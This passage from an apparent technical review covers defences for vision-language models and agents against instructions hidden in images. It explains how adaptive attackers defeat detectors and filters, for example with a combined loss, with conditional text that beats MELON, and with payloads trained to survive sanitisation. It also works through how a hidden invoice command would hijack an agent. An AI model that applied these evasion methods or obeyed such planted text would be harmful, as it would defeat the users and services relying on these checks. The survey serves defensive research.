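The tests are also too small to establish the false-alarm rate that a platform needs. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags at most nine clean images in a million, researchers would have to test it on about 333,000 clean images with no false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* has 9,175 clean test pages, and *MPIDetector* used 1,072 clean images.

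The collection of the *BrowseSafe++* data shows the problem in a working service. Over a year, a deployed browser agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages, and Chen and colleagues added about 549,000 others that matched suspicious patterns of words. After they removed duplicates, three models judged each page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six votes called it a real injection. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, passed. Even if all of those had come from the classifier's own flags, only about one flag in ten would have been right. (The judging models may also have made mistakes.)

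A platform can pass the flagged images to a second detector. If this detector also had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors were independent of the first one's, 81 attacks and about 1,000 false alarms would still be flagged. But different detectors tend to misclassify the same harmless images. If the second detector repeated a fifth of the first one's false alarms, about 20,000 would remain. Using two detectors still saves money, because a service could run a frontier model only on the pages that a small trained detector flags. In the text tests, frontier models cost $19 to $181 per 1,000 pages, compared with $0.18 for the small detector.

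### Attackers who know the detector

Most of these tests did not use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must defeat. Such attacks were already a problem for detectors of adversarial perturbations in 2017, when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

An attacker who computes a perturbation already minimises a loss that measures how far the model is from the answer he wants. He can add the detector to the same calculation:

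minimise L_model(x + δ) + c · L_detector(x + δ)  subject to  |δᵢ| ≤ ε

L_detector falls as the detector's confidence that the image is clean rises, and c sets how much weight the attacker gives this term. If the detector is a neural network and the attacker has its weights, the attacker can use its gradient to evade it, as Tang and colleagues did to get stego images past a steganalysis network.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that research on language models has forgotten this lesson. New defences usually face a fixed list of old attacks, or automated attacks that take no account of the defence. The researchers, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. All their attacks repeat the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring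 them, selecting the best and updating the method. They carried it out in four ways:

- Gradient attacks calculate which changes of words would bring the model closer to the attacker's goal.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model as the attacker. It makes five attempts per session, sees the response and a score each time, and learns from the results.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite earlier attempts, while another model scores each new one from 1 to 10. The search sends the target at most 800 queries.
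- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition for $20,000 in prizes.

The table lists the success rates of the automated attacks. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so small differences between rows mean little. The rows for filters, MELON and prompting defences against injection are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
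|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
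| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters the input | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters the input | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters the input | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the model still repeats a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
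| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | Search | 89% |

The gradient attack, used only on RPO, succeeded 96% of the time.

The four filters are the defences most similar to detectors for VLM inputs. Without any defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks, and the search attack needed a median of 13 queries when it succeeded. PIGuard resisted best, raising the median to 46 queries, but task completion fell to 39%. With PromptGuard, the model still completed 72% of its tasks, but the filter stopped very little. Many successful attacks looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many real ones.

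Data Sentinel and MELON rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Nasr and colleagues got around this without guessing the key, by rewarding their attacking model for text that made the target model repeat the key and still redirected its task. This reward is another form of the combined loss.

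MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the material, not the user. Attackers responded by adding a condition to the hidden text that told the model to behave innocently if its task was to summarise. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

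People were better attackers than the search program. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since dozens or hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program ran once.

A real attacker often has less information than the search program had in these tests. The program received the filters' confidence scores as well as their verdicts, whereas a stranger who emails an image to a company may never learn what happened to it. The underlying model also matters. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 49% with PIGuard. The researchers expect a larger budget would raise these figures but did not test this.

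Probes have the same weakness. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained models whose hidden payloads evaded probes, though a purpose-built test set made the payloads detectable again.

### Do the results carry over to images?

None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* took images, so the paper is only indirect evidence about detectors for VLM inputs. An attacker who has the weights of both the model and the detector can probably adapt images more easily than text, because gradients show which way to adjust each pixel, and pixels can change by small amounts. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text unreliable because words can only be swapped whole.

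In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen and colleagues used three methods to compute perturbations on open models, then tested them on the closed models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The highest success rate for a malicious tool call was 10%, and almost all the others were zero. Readable text in the image worked much better, especially after a language model had refined it using the target's responses, which raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4.7 from 6% to 47%. Such an attack is essentially a text injection delivered as an image, so a detector that reads the text and classifies it will probably share the weaknesses of text filters.

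Tests on web pages also show that a fixed list of attacks can make agents look safer than they are. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues first replayed injections from their collection against seven agents, and these succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks. When they let a program revise each failed injection, with up to 64 attempts in all, the success rate rose to 31% on Claude Sonnet 5, 65% on GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% on the other five.

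### What the defender can do that the attacker cannot

The attacker can usually adapt after the defence is set, but the defender controls the system in which the attack has to work, and can keep part of a check secret or choose it at random for each image. The human competition suggests that even a fixed secret slows attackers down. With MELON in place, the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode fell from 11.1% to 0.4% in one scenario. On GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, so the benefit is uneven.

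MELON always used a summary as its second request, and one condition in the attack text was enough to get around it. A service could instead pick the request at random from a large collection, a defence Nasr and colleagues did not test. For images, it could vary the size or position of the picture. Suppose a hidden instruction works on 60% of randomly altered copies, and the service compares the answers for three of them. If the outcomes are independent, the instruction works on all three in 0.6³ ≈ 22% of cases and on none in 0.4³ ≈ 6%. In the other 72%, the answers differ and the service detects the attack. An attacker whose instruction works on 95% of copies escapes detection 86% of the time, but may have to alter more of the picture. When Bailey and colleagues moved their adversarial patch to random positions, it had to cover about half the picture instead of 7%.

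The defender can also inspect the exact pixels that the model receives. This matters most against scaling attacks, whose text appears only in the shrunken image. *BrowseSafe++* gives indirect evidence that the form of the input makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 nano had an F1 score of 78 on its best text version of the pages but only 38 on screenshots of them. GPT-OSS 20B found 74% of the attacks in its best text version and 88% when an alarm in any of the three versions counted. But checking several versions also combines their false alarms. GPT-OSS 20B wrongly flagged 35% of the clean pages in one version alone, so its combined false alarm rate must be at least that high.

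Retraining has been tested for longer than the other defences. In Tang and colleagues' multi-round tests, it restored much of the detection, but only until the hiding program adapted again. Training on a fixed set of attacks gives less protection. Against MetaSecAlign, 2% of standard attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, work on vision models has shown that training helps only if new attacks are computed against the model during training, and then only against the kinds of attack included.

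Logs provide examples for retraining, as the injections from real websites in *BrowseSafe++* show. Logs may also expose an attacker who is still experimenting. In *Repeat-After-Me*, successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds with 32 candidate images each, or about 540 queries. A service might notice hundreds of nearly identical documents from one account, even if its detector classified each one as clean. Chen and colleagues did not let the defender react this way. However, attackers can practise on a different model from the one they target. Injections refined on Claude Opus 4.7 made GPT-5.5 call the attacker's tool in 20% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%, with no earlier queries to either.

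## Removing hidden content without detecting it

An active warden alters every image, as the wartime censors reworded telegrams, so he doesn't have to decide which ones are suspicious. This process, which security engineers call sanitisation, may destroy any hidden message. Unlike a detector, it raises no false alarms and needs no reviewers, but it also alters every clean image. Its usefulness depends on whether the alteration destroys the payload but preserves what users need from their pictures.

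### What each alteration destroys

| Alteration | Destroys | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising the lowest bits | LSB payloads | Payloads that rely on larger changes |
| JPEG recompression | LSB payloads and much fine detail | Strong changes to coarse patterns, and legible text |
| Shrinking | Payloads in single pixels | Coarse patterns and larger text; it also brings out the text of scaling attacks |
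| Smoothing | Fine patterns and isolated changed pixels | Coarse patterns and text with thick strokes |
| Added noise | Weak payloads | Payloads that spread each bit over many pixels |
| Regeneration by a diffusion model | Most invisible payloads | Anything the model treats as part of the picture |

Payloads in the lowest bits can be removed with the least damage to the image. Overwriting the lowest bit of every colour value with a random one leaves a PSNR of 51 dB, the same as hiding a message in all of those bits. If the attacker may have used the three lowest bits, the defender has to overwrite all three, which raises the mean squared error to 10.5 and lowers the PSNR to about 38 dB.

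JPEG recompression removes hidden data by rounding. Suppose a file stores a coefficient in steps of 10, and an attacker hides a bit by raising it from 40 to 50. Saving the picture again with the same steps preserves the difference. With steps of 24, however, both 40 and 50 round to 48 and the bit is lost. A warden should therefore change the quality setting, preferably at random, because an attacker who knows the new steps can make the change large enough to survive. Raising the coefficient to 70, for example, would give 72 after rounding instead of 48.

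The order of smoothing and shrinking also matters. In the simplest scaling attack, shrinking keeps only one pixel from each block of sixteen, and the attacker darkens those pixels to form letters. Smoothing before shrinking cuts the contrast of the hidden letters from 100 levels to about 6, and a median filter removes such isolated pixels completely. Smoothing after shrinking is too late because the letters are already solid.

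A service must also sanitise the file before passing it to any component. If the vision encoder receives a cleaned copy but a code-running tool gets the original upload, a payload that the tool is meant to decode will reach it intact.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Pathade filtered or recompressed images before passing them to the models. Median filtering cut the overall attack success rate from 24.3% to 16.8%, Gaussian smoothing (a weighted blur) cut it to 14.2%, and strong JPEG recompression roughly halved it, to 11.7%. But Li and colleagues still recovered 92% to 100% of the characters hidden with Odysseus after any single alteration they tested, including median filtering.

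These percentages measure different things. Pathade counted answers that changed in line with the hidden prompt, while Li and colleagues counted characters that their extraction program read correctly. A model can refuse an instruction that the program has read perfectly. Pathade's payloads also probably act as weak disturbances rather than as readable text, so any treatment that dampens small changes will weaken them.

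Some of the alterations in the Odysseus tests were also mild. The JPEG test used a filter that discards high-frequency coefficients, which is only part of what real JPEG compression does. The resizing test scaled images to between 80% and 120% of their original size, whereas the older Claude models shrink a 3840 × 2160 screenshot to 38% of its width. The results therefore do not show that an Odysseus payload survives an ordinary service's preprocessing.

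The biggest difference is that Li and colleagues trained their hiding network against alterations.

### Training a payload to survive

Like HiDDeN, on which it is modelled, Odysseus has a noise layer between its encoder and its decoder. With c for the cover and m for the message, the training lowers

L_message = average over random alterations t of ‖ m − Dec( t( Enc(c, m) ) ) ‖²

In each training step, the program hides a message, applies a randomly chosen alteration and measures how many bits the decoder gets wrong. It then traces the errors back through the alteration to the encoder and adjusts both networks to reduce them. Patterns that the alterations wipe out don't help the decoder, so the encoder gradually moves the message into patterns that survive.

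A durable pattern spreads each bit over many pixels. Odysseus hides 32 bits in a tile of 128 × 128 pixels, which has 49,152 colour values, so each bit can draw on 1,536 of them. The strongest noise in the tests had a standard deviation of 0.2, or 51 levels if the network's colour values run from 0 to 1. Averaged over 1,536 values, that noise shrinks to

51 / √1,536 ≈ 1.3 levels

If the encoder moves each of those values by four levels in a direction the decoder knows, the signal is three times the remaining noise. This is why Odysseus recovered every character despite noise that would badly disfigure the picture. LSB hiding puts each bit in a single value, so the decoder cannot average out the noise.

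The method hides less data in exchange for robustness. A picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels holds 64 such tiles, or 256 bytes including the check bits, which is far less than full LSB hiding can hold but enough for a short instruction. Most of the robustness seems to come from the training, since the check bits improved accuracy by at most four percentage points in any test. The repeated copies mattered mainly for resizing, where accuracy was 85% with one copy and 97% with three.

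Choosing at random from a list of common alterations helps a warden little against such a payload, because the training already averages over random choices from such a list. An alteration that the attacker did not train against does much more damage, as JPEG compression did to the HiDDeN decoder trained without noise. Combinations also work better than single alterations, and three in a row made most of the Odysseus characters unreadable. An attacker can train against combinations too, but will then need a shorter message or stronger changes to the image, which are easier to detect.

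Pathade also tested random preprocessing. It lowered attack success by 21%, less than the 28% from recompressing only the images that looked risky. But his images were not optimised against any particular treatment, so the test could not measure the main benefit of randomness, which is to prevent such optimisation.

### Lessons from watermark removal

Researchers have studied removing hidden marks most thoroughly in watermarking, where the person removing the mark is the attacker. The defender of a VLM can use the same program to remove content that an attacker has hidden.

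Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, start by converting the image into an embedding, another representation of it. They add random noise to the embedding and let a generative model reconstruct a clean picture from the result. The noise drowns the watermark, and the model fills in the damaged detail from what it has learned about images. They prove that after this treatment, any detector with a false-positive rate α has a miss rate β of at least

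β ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − LΔ/σ )

Here Δ is the distance between the marked and unmarked images, σ is the strength of the noise, and L describes how much the embedding stretches or shrinks that distance. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In one test, σ was 1.16 times Δ and L was at most 1, so LΔ/σ was at most 0.86. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean images must therefore miss at least about 93% of the marked ones, even if it has the secret key.

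This guarantee requires heavy noise if a warden adds it directly to the pixels, because Δ sums the changes over the whole image. An LSB payload of 960 bits changes about 480 values by one level, which gives Δ = √480 ≈ 22. The bound then requires noise of about 25 levels on every colour value, for a PSNR of 20 dB before the reconstruction. Dropping the lowest bit makes the marked and unmarked images identical, so L is zero and the payload is removed at a PSNR of 51 dB. The bound requires so much noise because it also covers a detector that has the exact original image. Real extraction programs don't have it, and they fail at much lower noise levels.

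Zhao and colleagues attacked four watermarking schemes on 500 photographs and 500 generated images. Regeneration removed over 99% of the marks made by three of the schemes, which change a typical colour value by two or three levels. The fourth, StegaStamp, changes values by nearly ten levels and visibly blurs the picture. Only a diffusion model with a lot of added noise removed its marks.

The treatment can alter an image more than the watermark did. For one of the three weaker schemes, Zhao and colleagues report a removal rate of 98% at a PSNR above 30 dB. At 30 dB, a typical colour value has changed by 8 levels, whereas the watermark changed it by 2.4.

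Text payloads are more fragile than these watermarks. The 32-bit schemes report a watermark if at least 23 bits match, so a mark counts as removed even when 22 bits, or 69%, are still correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, only 0.69⁸ ≈ 5% of eight-bit characters would be intact. Strong error correction could save a very short message, but it would greatly reduce capacity.

### Can any watermark resist removal?

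A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power can erase without seriously damaging quality, while a weak watermark survives only a specified set of alterations. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result, that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has a way to judge whether an output is still good and a way to make small random changes that often preserve its quality.

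The attacker changes the output slightly, keeps the new version if it is no worse, and repeats. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice among all the good outputs. A detector with few false positives can flag only a small share of these outputs as watermarked, so it will probably not flag the result. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or the watermarking method. Zhang and colleagues used this attack to remove the watermarks of three text schemes and two image schemes, with only minor losses in quality.

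The argument is weakest for a VLM's defender in its notion of quality, which accepts any equally good substitute for the original. That suits a student who wants to hide that a program wrote an essay and can accept any other essay that would earn the same grade, but a user who uploads an invoice needs that invoice, with the same amounts. The proof by Zhao and colleagues fits the defender's task better because it also limits how far the cleaned picture can differ from the original. If a denoiser restores a clean photograph well after noise is added, it almost always restores the watermarked version equally well. A service can therefore test its sanitiser on clean images alone to learn what it will do to stego images, provided the hidden changes are small.

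The method of Zhao and colleagues starts the diffusion process from a noisy version of the marked image, which may still contain traces of the mark. CtrlRegen, a later attack described in the survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), starts from fresh noise instead. This noise contains no trace of the mark or the picture, so the content has to come from separate guidance.

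Watermark designers have responded by putting the mark in the content itself. Tree-Ring, a scheme for diffusion models, changes the generated picture while keeping it similar in appearance and meaning. Its marks resisted regeneration in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who recommend this approach even though the mark becomes "somewhat 'visible'". A payload that a VLM can read can also be part of the content, so regeneration may not remove it.

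### Content that the model itself reads

Sanitisation removes payloads that need a decoding tool more easily than payloads a vision-language model can read directly. A tool-decoded payload depends on detail that has no meaning to a person or a generative model, so a sanitiser can discard it. A model-readable payload works because the model's image encoder responds to it, and a sanitiser has to preserve most of what the encoder responds to if the model is still to understand the picture.

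A 3 × 3 median filter can remove faint text if its strokes are thin enough. The filter replaces each pixel with the median of the nine pixels in the block centred on it. A stroke one pixel wide fills at most three of the nine and disappears, while a stroke two pixels wide fills six and keeps its full contrast. The filter has the same effect on a footnote as on an attacker's text. A diffusion model that can redraw legible writing will redraw the attacker's text too.

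Purification by diffusion adds noise to an image and lets a diffusion model remove it along with the perturbation. This should work better against computed perturbations, which look more like noise. But an attacker can use a diffusion model to make the perturbation. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CloakDiff, a program that does this to stop strangers from using VLMs to extract personal details from people's photographs. CloakDiff steers the denoising so that the picture still looks natural but VLMs misdescribe it.

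CloakDiff also hides the original photograph inside the altered one, so that its owner can recover it later. JPEG compression damages this hidden copy much more than it weakens the change aimed at the model. It lowers the PSNR of the recovered photograph from 44.4 dB to 30.3 dB, so a typical error grows from 1.5 levels to about 8. Even saving the file as a PNG, which is lossless apart from rounding the colours to whole numbers, lowers the PSNR to 36.4 dB. But JPEG compression, a reduction in colour depth and a purification method called DiffPure only slightly changed how badly two VLMs, BLIP and LLaVA, described the pictures.

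This is good evidence that purification can fail, but it covers only attacks that mislead a model about what a picture shows. Lu and colleagues measured how much the models' captions differed from the originals and did not try to make a model follow an instruction. The purifier might still remove the finer perturbations that make LLaVA output a chosen sentence.

Nor did they compute their images against the purifier. An adaptive attacker can include it in the same calculation that produces the perturbation:

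minimise  average over random noise of L( f(q, P(x + δ)), y* )

P is the purifier, and the rest is the loss for a chosen answer y* to a question q about the picture x. The purifier adds fresh noise each time, so the attacker averages over many runs, just as Odysseus was trained over many alterations. This takes much more computation than an ordinary perturbation and requires a copy of the purifier or a similar model. Zhao and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own method. A neural embedding can greatly magnify certain small changes, so a mark that follows the direction of an adversarial perturbation would better resist regeneration that uses such an embedding, but it would have no advantage against methods that add noise directly to the pixels.

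### Hardening the encoder

Instead of cleaning the image, a developer can make the encoder less sensitive to small changes. In adversarial training, the program computes the most harmful perturbation it can find for each training picture and then adjusts the encoder to resist it. One form of this training is

minimise  average over x of  max ‖ F(x + δ) − F₀(x) ‖²  subject to  |δᵢ| ≤ ε

F₀ is the original encoder, and F is trained to give a perturbed picture nearly the same vectors that F₀ gives the clean one. The language model can stay as it is, because the vectors for clean pictures should barely change. Many VLMs use encoders from the CLIP family, and Pathade points out that a weakness in CLIP spreads to all of them. A hardened version could spread in the same way. Pathade mentions Sim-CLIP+, a defence by Hossain and Kumar, as an example of work on robustness to gradient attacks and jailbreaks.

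An encoder that fully met this training goal would also lose faint legitimate content. Suppose that a white page has a pixel value of 255, a faint pencil note on it has a value of 240, and the developer trains with ε = 8. A page on which the note has a value of 247.5 is within 8 levels of both the annotated page and the blank one. The encoder would therefore have to give all three pages almost the same vectors, and the model could not read the note. In general, such an encoder would lose everything with a contrast of up to 2ε, here 16 levels.

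The faint instructions that Nagaraja and colleagues wrote into photographs were up to 20 levels brighter than their surroundings, so this encoder could still read them. Blocking them would take an ε of at least 10, which would also make the model miss faded receipts and light stamps of the same contrast. Blocking the 16-level perturbations that changed how GPT-5 described pictures would take an ε of 16, and the model would then miss details with contrasts of up to 32 levels. Real encoders don't fully meet the training goal, so they lose less detail but also give weaker protection.

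The training also does not cover attacks that exceed its limit on perturbations. The patches that Bailey and colleagues tested could take any colour values within a small area, and an attack written on a sign needs no perturbation at all.

Pathade proposes running several independent encoders side by side. He reports that this stopped 68% of his attacks and kept 96.4% of the model's ordinary performance. These figures deserve the same caution as his others. An attacker can also compute one perturbation for many encoders at once, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did for eight.

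### The damage to clean images

Pathade reports that his filtering reduced PSNR by 1.2 dB and his recompression reduced it by 1.8 dB. His whole set of defences, including the detectors, added 28 milliseconds per image and lowered the models' scores on standard benchmarks by 1.4%. These averages do not show the cases in which sanitisation does serious harm.

On a page scanned at 150 dots per inch, the lowercase letters of 8-point type are about 8 pixels tall, with strokes less than two pixels wide. Halving the resolution leaves the letters 4 pixels tall, and a median filter can then erase strokes completely. A model may still guess the words from context, but context usually can't restore a digit in an account number.

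Regeneration carries a worse risk. Stable Diffusion compresses each square of 8 × 8 pixels, with its 192 colour values, into four numbers. One of those small letters fills about one square, so the model has to redraw it from very little information. If it turns a blurry 3 into a sharp 8, the error is hard to notice, whereas a blurred digit at least looks unreliable.

In medical images, the smallest details can matter most. Radiologists look for specks of calcium in mammograms that may measure only a few tenths of a millimetre. At 0.1 millimetres per pixel, a speck 0.2 millimetres across covers 2 × 2 pixels. A 3 × 3 median filter never finds more than four bright pixels among its nine, so it deletes the speck. If the speck was 100 levels brighter than the tissue around it, in a greyscale image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the loss changes the mean squared error by

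4 × 100² / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

This corresponds to a PSNR of about 62 dB, which is better than invisible LSB hiding achieves. A service that judges its sanitiser by PSNR would rate this as nearly perfect. It would have to test the sanitiser on the tasks its users perform, such as reading amounts from invoices or finding lesions in scans.

Li and colleagues raise the same objection to using regeneration against Odysseus. They accept that it could in principle destroy their payloads, but say it would reduce image quality and add delay. They did not test it. A service might accept these drawbacks for holiday photographs but not for X-rays.

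Sanitisation also removes useful hidden marks. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have pledged to watermark the images their models generate, and a platform that regenerates every upload would erase many of the invisible marks along with attackers' payloads. The platform could check for watermarks first and record the result, but only for schemes whose detectors it can run.

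## Limiting what a hidden instruction can do

Filtering and regeneration have to keep the text in an image legible so that the model can still read documents such as invoices. Some hidden instructions will therefore get through, and defenders can prepare by limiting what the model can do after it reads an untrusted image. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a strict aim in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Hidden text may still mislead the model but gains no access to its tools.

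Limiting what a hidden instruction can do requires no detector, so this defence has no false-positive rate. It works the same way whether the instruction is hidden with faint letters, perturbations or a scaling attack.

### Planning before the picture arrives

An agent is much harder to hijack if it chooses its actions before it reads anything a stranger has written. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. Before the model opens the calendar, it writes a plan to read the calendar and then email John at his known address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email, because that text comes from the calendar.

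In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a stricter design that uses two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted material, and a privileged model, which never sees that material, plans and uses tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, ordinary software stores it under a placeholder such as $VAR$. The privileged model can then tell the software to send a message to $VAR$ without reading the stored text, which might be an instruction instead of an address.

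CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on this design. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL adds to this design by having the interpreter record where every value came from and who may read it. A policy checks these records before allowing or denying each tool call. Developers write the policies in advance as small functions. One might forbid payments to any account number from an untrusted source.

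### One invoice with a hidden command

Suppose that a user gives an assistant a photographed invoice and asks it to add the total to an expenses sheet. An attacker has written a command into the photograph in faint letters, telling the assistant to email the sheet to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the request and the picture together and may carry out both. With CaMeL, the same picture goes through these steps:

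1. The privileged model receives only the user's sentence. It writes a plan to get the total from the picture as a number and add that number to the sheet.
2. The interpreter passes the picture to the quarantined model, in this case a VLM. Suppose that this model reads the faint letters and tries to obey. It has no email tool, so all it can do is return an answer.
3. The interpreter accepts only a number, so a sentence about emailing the sheet fails the check.
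4. The interpreter marks the number as coming from the picture and consults the policy for adding a row. The sheet belongs to the user, so the policy allows it.

The plan has no step that sends an email. Knowing exactly how the system works would not help the attacker add one, because the plan was complete before any model looked at the picture. A hidden message that a tool must decode would also fail, because no step runs a decoding program.

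The records matter more if the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice, because the account number then has to come from the picture. A strict policy would refuse the payment or ask the user first. Such rules also block legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues show a plan that reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him a message. One of their rules forbids messages to recipients whose addresses come from untrusted sources. This stops an attacker who has posted a false address for Bob, but it also stops the user if Bob's real address appears only in the channel. Their extension can check such rules against the written plan, so the system can reject or repair a bad plan before making any tool calls.

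### What separation cannot block

The attacker could instead make the quarantined model misread the invoice. If the faint letters turn a total of 480 into 4,800, the model returns a valid number and the interpreter enters it in the sheet. CaMeL records that the number came from the picture but has no other source for the true amount. Perturbations that make a model misdescribe a picture have the same effect without containing any command.

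A false description does more harm when it decides what the agent does next. If the plan is to pay an invoice today when it is marked urgent and next month otherwise, the attacker needs to control only one yes-or-no answer. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) point out in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that a single bit can be enough to steer the privileged model into a branch the attacker wants.

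CaMeL also trusts the user, so it does little against a jailbreak such as Odysseus, in which the user supplies both the request and the decoder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the user's prompt from the model's input before it writes a reply, which prevents some manipulation by users. Finally, the guarantees are only as good as the policies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes checking whether a policy captures what the user meant as an open research problem, so a payment rule that is too loose will let a bad payment through even if the interpreter enforces it perfectly. (*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same point about the software that enforces the policy, which has to work correctly.)

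### Agents that operate a screen

For agents that work through text-based tools, the protection seems to reduce task performance very little. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of such agents, with comparable task performance. Protecting agents that operate screens is harder because the planner must decide what to click without seeing what is on the screen.

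In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan covering every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice that may or may not appear. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and about 4 branches, while plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches. They tested the method on 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection. A single plan succeeded on 28.4% of the tasks. At least one of five plans succeeded on 56.9%, but a user would benefit from this only if there were a way to identify the working plan.

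Attackers can also target the branches written into the plan. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the quarantined model returned the advertisement's position and the agent clicked on it. The researchers also perturbed the pixels of an advertisement so that the model returned the wrong coordinates, and this worked even when a second model checked the first model's answer.

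Two systems from October 2026 let the planner see the trusted parts of the screen. Seip and colleagues' SA-CUA covers everything by default and uncovers only what fixed rules identify as the application's own menus, labels and controls. The quarantined model can read the covered parts, but the planner can't see a value from them until a separate check has approved it. If a forum post names a software package called termcolor, for example, a component that has not seen the post first uses trusted sources to work out which package to expect, and ordinary software then compares the two names. An attacker can make this comparison fail but can't get a package of their choice approved.

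*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) writes a small new program for each action instead of one plan for the whole task. In the paper's example, a user wants to copy a customer review into a product's Description field. The program fixes the action and the field before any model reads the review, so the review can supply only the text to be typed. If the review contains an instruction to use the Title field, the agent copies that instruction into the description as ordinary text. The component that looks for the field is given a masked screen, so a perturbed advertisement can't move the click.

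The following figures are the shares of tasks completed without any attack:

| System and test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for screens | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CUA with Qwen3.8-27B, 36 desktop tasks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| SA-CUA with GPT-5.6 Luna, same tasks | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Secure-CUA, average of three models, 400 web tasks | 55.1% | 13.2% | 53.6% |

Secure-CUA seems to have almost no downside, but it assumes the system already knows which parts of the screen to trust. SA-CUA has to work this out. On 160 hand-labelled screens, its rules wrongly covered 62% to 77% of the trusted items, but they also covered all the free text that a stranger could have written. A competing method that asked a model to find and cover the untrusted parts of web pages missed 37% to 44% of such text. Secure-CUA and SA-CUA were also tested on different tasks, so having to work out what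 to trust explains only part of the gap between their results.

Choudhary and colleagues also measured running time and token use, but they did not attack their system in any of these tests. Seip and colleagues tested their system, SA-CUA, on 65 tasks in which an injection claimed that some harmful action was necessary for the user's goal. The injection succeeded in 46% of the tasks against the unprotected Qwen agent and 38.5% against the GPT agent, but never against SA-CUA. SA-CUA still cannot complete some tasks. For example, an agent told to buy a laptop that meets a certain condition may find the condition mentioned only in the seller's own text, which no trusted source can confirm.

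### Previews, size limits and confirmation

Trail of Bits recommends a simpler measure that doesn't require a new architecture, a preview that shows the user the exact picture the model receives. This works well against scaling attacks because the hidden text is visible in the shrunken copy. The company also wants previews in command-line tools and programming interfaces, where users often see no picture. A preview helps much less against faint text and hardly at all against a perturbation, because the original and the preview both look normal. It also doesn't help when an agent takes screenshots while its user is doing something else.

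A service can also refuse pictures larger than the model's input size instead of silently shrinking them. A user with a 3840 × 2160 pixel screenshot would then have to shrink it before uploading, and would see any hidden text that appeared. This is inconvenient, but it removes the difference between the picture the user sees and the one the model receives, which the attack depends on.

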